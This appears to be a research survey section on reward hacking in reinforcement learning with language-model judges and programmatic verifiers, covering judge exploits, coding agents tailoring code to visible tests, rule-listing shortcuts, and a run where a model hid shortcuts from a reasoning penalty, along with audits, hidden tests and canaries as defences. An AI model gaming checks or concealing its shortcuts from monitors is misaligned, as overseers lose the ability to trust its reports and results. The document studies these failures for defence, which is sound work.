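Newer judges have fixed much of this, but not all. Lyu and colleagues tested two Qwen judges from 2026 with 14 non-answers on 471 maths problems. Qwen3.8-27B accepted no non-answer on more than 1.5 per cent of problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rejected nearly all of them but accepted one, a single symbol, on 84.7 per cent of problems. That judge would look fairly safe on an average over many exploits, but a policy can game it with just that one.

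Fluent wrong solutions are harder to fix. Wang's *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* tested 12 pairings of policy and judge on school maths. The judges saw no reference answer, so they had to find the mistakes themselves. The table shows results for a 0.5-billion-parameter policy on held-out problems over 150 steps.

| Judge | Answers accepted, before → after | Answers correct, before → after |
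|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Acceptance by the judge rose in all 11 pairings where Wang measured it, but held-out accuracy never rose by more than 4 points. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with the answer key as the reward raised its accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judge had limited that policy's improvement. The smaller policy did not clearly improve even with the answer key as the reward.

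Wang also asked whether the judge's own ability matters more than its lead over the policy. A 0.5-billion-parameter policy fooled its 3-billion-parameter judge 3.5 times sooner than a 1.5-billion-parameter policy fooled its 7-billion-parameter judge. If the lead mattered most, the smaller policy should have taken at least as long, because its judge had the larger lead. Judges that were better at separating right from wrong answers at the start also ended up accepting fewer wrong ones.

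This is evidence against relying on the gap alone, but 12 pairings are too few to distinguish the two explanations statistically. Only one pairing had a judge smaller than the policy, and that judge could solve the problems about as well as the policy. Within a model family, the larger judge is still the better choice, but two judges of the same size may not be equally robust.

### Shortcuts through exact checks

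Replacing the judge with a program removes the risk of persuasion, but the policy can still pass by doing something easier than the intended task. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains and asked for the rule that explains which ones head east. The verifier checks only whether the proposed rule gives each train the right label, so a response that lists the eastbound trains passes without stating any rule.

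To detect this, Helff and colleagues rename every train and car and test the same answer again. A real rule, such as one about red cars, still passes, while a list of names fails.

GPT-5 and Olmo 3 models, which were trained with verifiable rewards, took this shortcut, while the tested models without such training, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, never did. Across all models, 40 shortcuts were taken on the ten easier levels and 458 on the ten harder ones. GPT-5-mini took none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

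The commercial models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show that the training caused this. Helff and colleagues provide stronger evidence from a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of one model, one with the original verifier and one with a verifier that renamed the objects. The share of answers that passed only before renaming started to grow midway through training in the first copy but stayed near zero in the second.

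In *EvilGenie* (2026, first released in November 2025), Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld measured how often finished coding agents cheat when cheating is easy. They gave agents 154 hard programming problems in a folder that also held the test cases and the testing script. The table shows how often each agent wrote code to fit the specific test cases instead of solving the problem.

| Agent | Clear problems (145) | Ambiguous problems (9) |
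|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 0.7% | 44.4% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4 | 2.1% | 33.3% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 22.2% |

On the ambiguous problems, the tests reject some valid answers or contradict the instructions. There are only nine of these problems, so 44.4 per cent is four cases, but the difference from the clear problems is large for every agent. This suggests that false rejects can encourage gaming as well as waste good responses, because a correct program may fail unless the agent games the tests. Developers who make a gate stricter need to check that correct answers still pass.

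These agents are now several generations old. Gabor and colleagues also tested later models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a simpler setup and found no overall trend in cheating over time. Anthropic's reasoning models did cheat less over time, though they may now cheat on problems harder than those in the benchmark.

### Why some false accepts don't spread

Ordinary test suites have many holes, and training doesn't always make them matter more. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models for 400 steps on 250 simple tasks, using either the original tests (about three per task) or a larger set (about 105 per task). Zhang preregistered the main analyses.

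The weaker tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points but barely affected what the models learned. On new tasks, the main model scored 0.2 points lower than the version trained with the larger test set, and the analysis ruled out a gap of more than 0.75 points. The rate of false accepts stayed flat in two model families and fell in the third. About half of the false accepts in the main model's runs were programs with real bugs. Most of the rest came from disagreements between the two test sets.

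These false accepts had little in common. In the largest group that Zhang examined, all 55 wrong programs were different. A stock phrase that fools a judge on every problem gives training a much more consistent signal than such varied errors do.

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) tested this explanation in a tiny model that multiplies single-digit numbers. The checker always accepted exactly one wrong answer for each of 64 problems, but the researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, wrong answers made up about 13 per cent of accepted answers. After training, they made up 2.5 per cent when each problem had its own wrong answer and 16 per cent when all the problems shared one. True accuracy was 97 and 84 per cent respectively.

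This happens because all the problems share the model's parameters. When most problems reject a wrong answer, each rejection makes it less likely everywhere, including on the problem that accepts it. When most accept it, training makes it more likely everywhere. The size of the effect depended on the learning rate, and the ten runs with one shared answer ended between 2 and 56 per cent. But false accepts were more common when more problems shared the hole, in every setting where training converged.

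A check's average error rate is a poor measure of risk. Li and colleagues found that two repairs to the multiplication verifier could remove the same number of errors but result in true accuracies up to 38 points apart. Developers should first fix the errors that a model can exploit with the same behaviour on many prompts.

### What a gate can't see

A check can't penalise a fault it doesn't test for. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows this with a digit-replacement task whose verifier examined only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that was wrong except for those two digits. Before applying GRPO, the researchers fine-tuned a small model on a mixture of correct, wrongly accepted and rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4 per cent of the model's answers, but only 2.2 per cent were correct.

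Moya and colleagues also prove that no one can detect such a failure from the training record alone. If the check gives the same verdicts in a world where every accepted response is right and in one where some are wrong, the training runs will have the same responses, rewards and updates. A monitor that uses only this record must therefore give the same result in both, however long the record is. Detecting false accepts requires some other information about correctness, such as a person's review of the responses.

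Another risk of adding a check for visible signs of cheating is that the policy can pass it by hiding them. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) includes an accidental example from a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. A penalty for shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), wording about shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent during training, while features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

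If those solution features track the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the original penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. A veto on suspicious reasoning would create an even stronger incentive to leave shortcuts unmentioned. It would also make the reasoning less useful for finding exploits that the other checks miss.

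Some models disguise their shortcuts even without such a penalty. In Helff and colleagues' puzzles, GPT-5 sometimes formatted a list of individual cases to look like a general rule. A check that only required an answer to look like a rule would have accepted these answers.

### Auditing a check before training

The defence that takes the fewest resources is to look for false accepts before the policy learns to exploit them. To calculate exposure, a developer needs the judge's verdicts on a set of known exploits and a few thousand samples from the policy. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 samples, about 5 per cent of the responses in one training run.

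For code, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger set. The ranking of tasks by this count closely matched their ranking by false accepts during training, with a correlation of 0.80 (1 would be a perfect match). This kind of audit needs a better set of tests, and a developer who has one could train with it instead.

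Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, generates wrong responses designed to trigger common programming mistakes in verifiers. Ray built faulty verifiers on purpose and repaired them one step at a time:

| Verifier | Wrong responses accepted |
|---|---|
| Maths: takes the first number in the response | 83% |
| Also requires a marked final answer | 23% |
| Also reads numbers strictly | 0% |
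| Code: counts printed text as a result | 55% |
| Requires the function to return the result | 26% |
| Also runs hidden tests | 0% |

The zeros apply only to the mistakes that Ray generated, and deliberately faulty verifiers are weak evidence of how common these bugs are. The order of repairs is more useful, because one simple requirement removed most of the errors in maths.

A stricter verifier may, however, be able to read fewer responses. In a comparison of two open-source maths verifiers, the looser one accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers and the stricter one accepted none, but the stricter one could read only 76 per cent of the responses, compared with 90 per cent for the looser one. The stricter one rejected none of the 40 right answers in this test, though it might reject right answers in other formats.

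### Hidden tests and changing inputs

Hidden tests work by making a false solution fail. Keeping a faulty check secret does much less, because the policy still learns from the rewards which responses pass. In Ray's experiments, a search that saw only the rewards found an exploit within four attempts in all 100 trials, for both the maths verifier and one for tool calls. (It chose from a fixed list of response templates, so a policy that had to invent an exploit would need longer.)

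EvilGenie used hidden tests to detect cheating after the agents had finished. On clear problems, no program written around the visible test cases passed the hidden tests, so a gate that included those tests would have withheld the reward. But a few partial solutions from Claude Code passed both sets, because the tests covered too few kinds of input. A GPT-5 judge that read the programs caught all known cheating on clear problems and raised one false alarm. This result is encouraging but imprecise, because there were only 12 confirmed cases of cheating across clear and unclear problems combined. The agents had also never trained against the judge.

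Changing the inputs is a stronger version of the same idea when the change should not affect the correct behaviour. Helff and colleagues' renaming has the best direct evidence, since it kept the shortcut from developing during training. It works because names are irrelevant to the rule. Many open-ended tasks have no feature to change that is so clearly irrelevant, and there is little evidence on whether rotating ordinary tests or judges during training prevents gaming.

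Developers can also plant *canary cases*, tests that a system can pass only by cheating. Wahi added them to a system for improving prompts after agents had scored 100 per cent by reading stored answers, when their true pass rate was 68 per cent. Passing a canary should alert developers but never earn a reward, because training would then reinforce the cheating. Wahi also prevented this exploit by running the agents in isolated environments that didn't contain the answers.

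### Retraining the judge on known exploits

Zhao and colleagues repaired their judge by adding 20,000 examples to its 160,000 training examples. Each new example was the first sentence of a model-written solution, labelled as wrong. The retrained 7-billion-parameter judge accepted almost none of the ten near-empty responses, none of which were in its training data. It also agreed with human graders about as well as before. Asking judges to reason first or taking a majority vote was less reliable, and sometimes made the problem worse.

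The repair targets responses with no real content, so it may not help with complete solutions that contain a mistake, like those in Wang's experiments. Blocking one exploit can also lead the policy to another. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with one exploit blocked by a rule, and the policy still learned to exploit the judge in all four. In the two runs where they had blocked the exploit the policy originally settled on, a different one took hold only 10 and 20 steps later. A developer who retrains a judge should therefore repeat the audit with the new judge and the current policy, since training changes both factors in the exposure calculation.

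### Adding independent information

A second check lowers exposure if it rejects exploits that the first accepts. In the earlier example, the most dangerous exploit had an exposure of 6.1. If a second check with independent errors accepted it 10 per cent of the time, exposure would fall to 0.6, below the level at which any exploit spread in Lyu and colleagues' main runs. If the second check missed the same exploits as the first, as often happens in panels of similar judges, exposure would stay at 6.1. A stricter combination also leaves fewer passing responses in each group, so any exploit that still passes has a larger advantage.

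Checks of different kinds are less likely to miss the same flaws. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes earlier systems that combine rule-based checks of instructions with a preference model or a language model that judges whether the response fulfils the request. However, running another model throughout training takes additional memory and computation.

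Having a trusted source audit only some of the accepted answers can take less work than auditing them all. In the digit-replacement task, Moya and colleagues checked whether a random quarter of the accepted answers were actually correct and used the errors they found to correct each update. The correction makes those errors less likely without slowing the rise in total acceptance, so correct answers must replace them. The model reached 95.2 per cent correctness, compared with 97.2 per cent when they audited every accepted answer and 2.2 per cent with no audits.

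The audits in this experiment were always right, and the model made one simple kind of error. Human audits of medical advice or long programs would be slower and less reliable, and a random sample could miss a rare exploit until training had made it common. Even so, the result suggests that a developer with a limited budget for trusted labels should spend part of it on labeling responses that pass the check during training, when new exploits appear.
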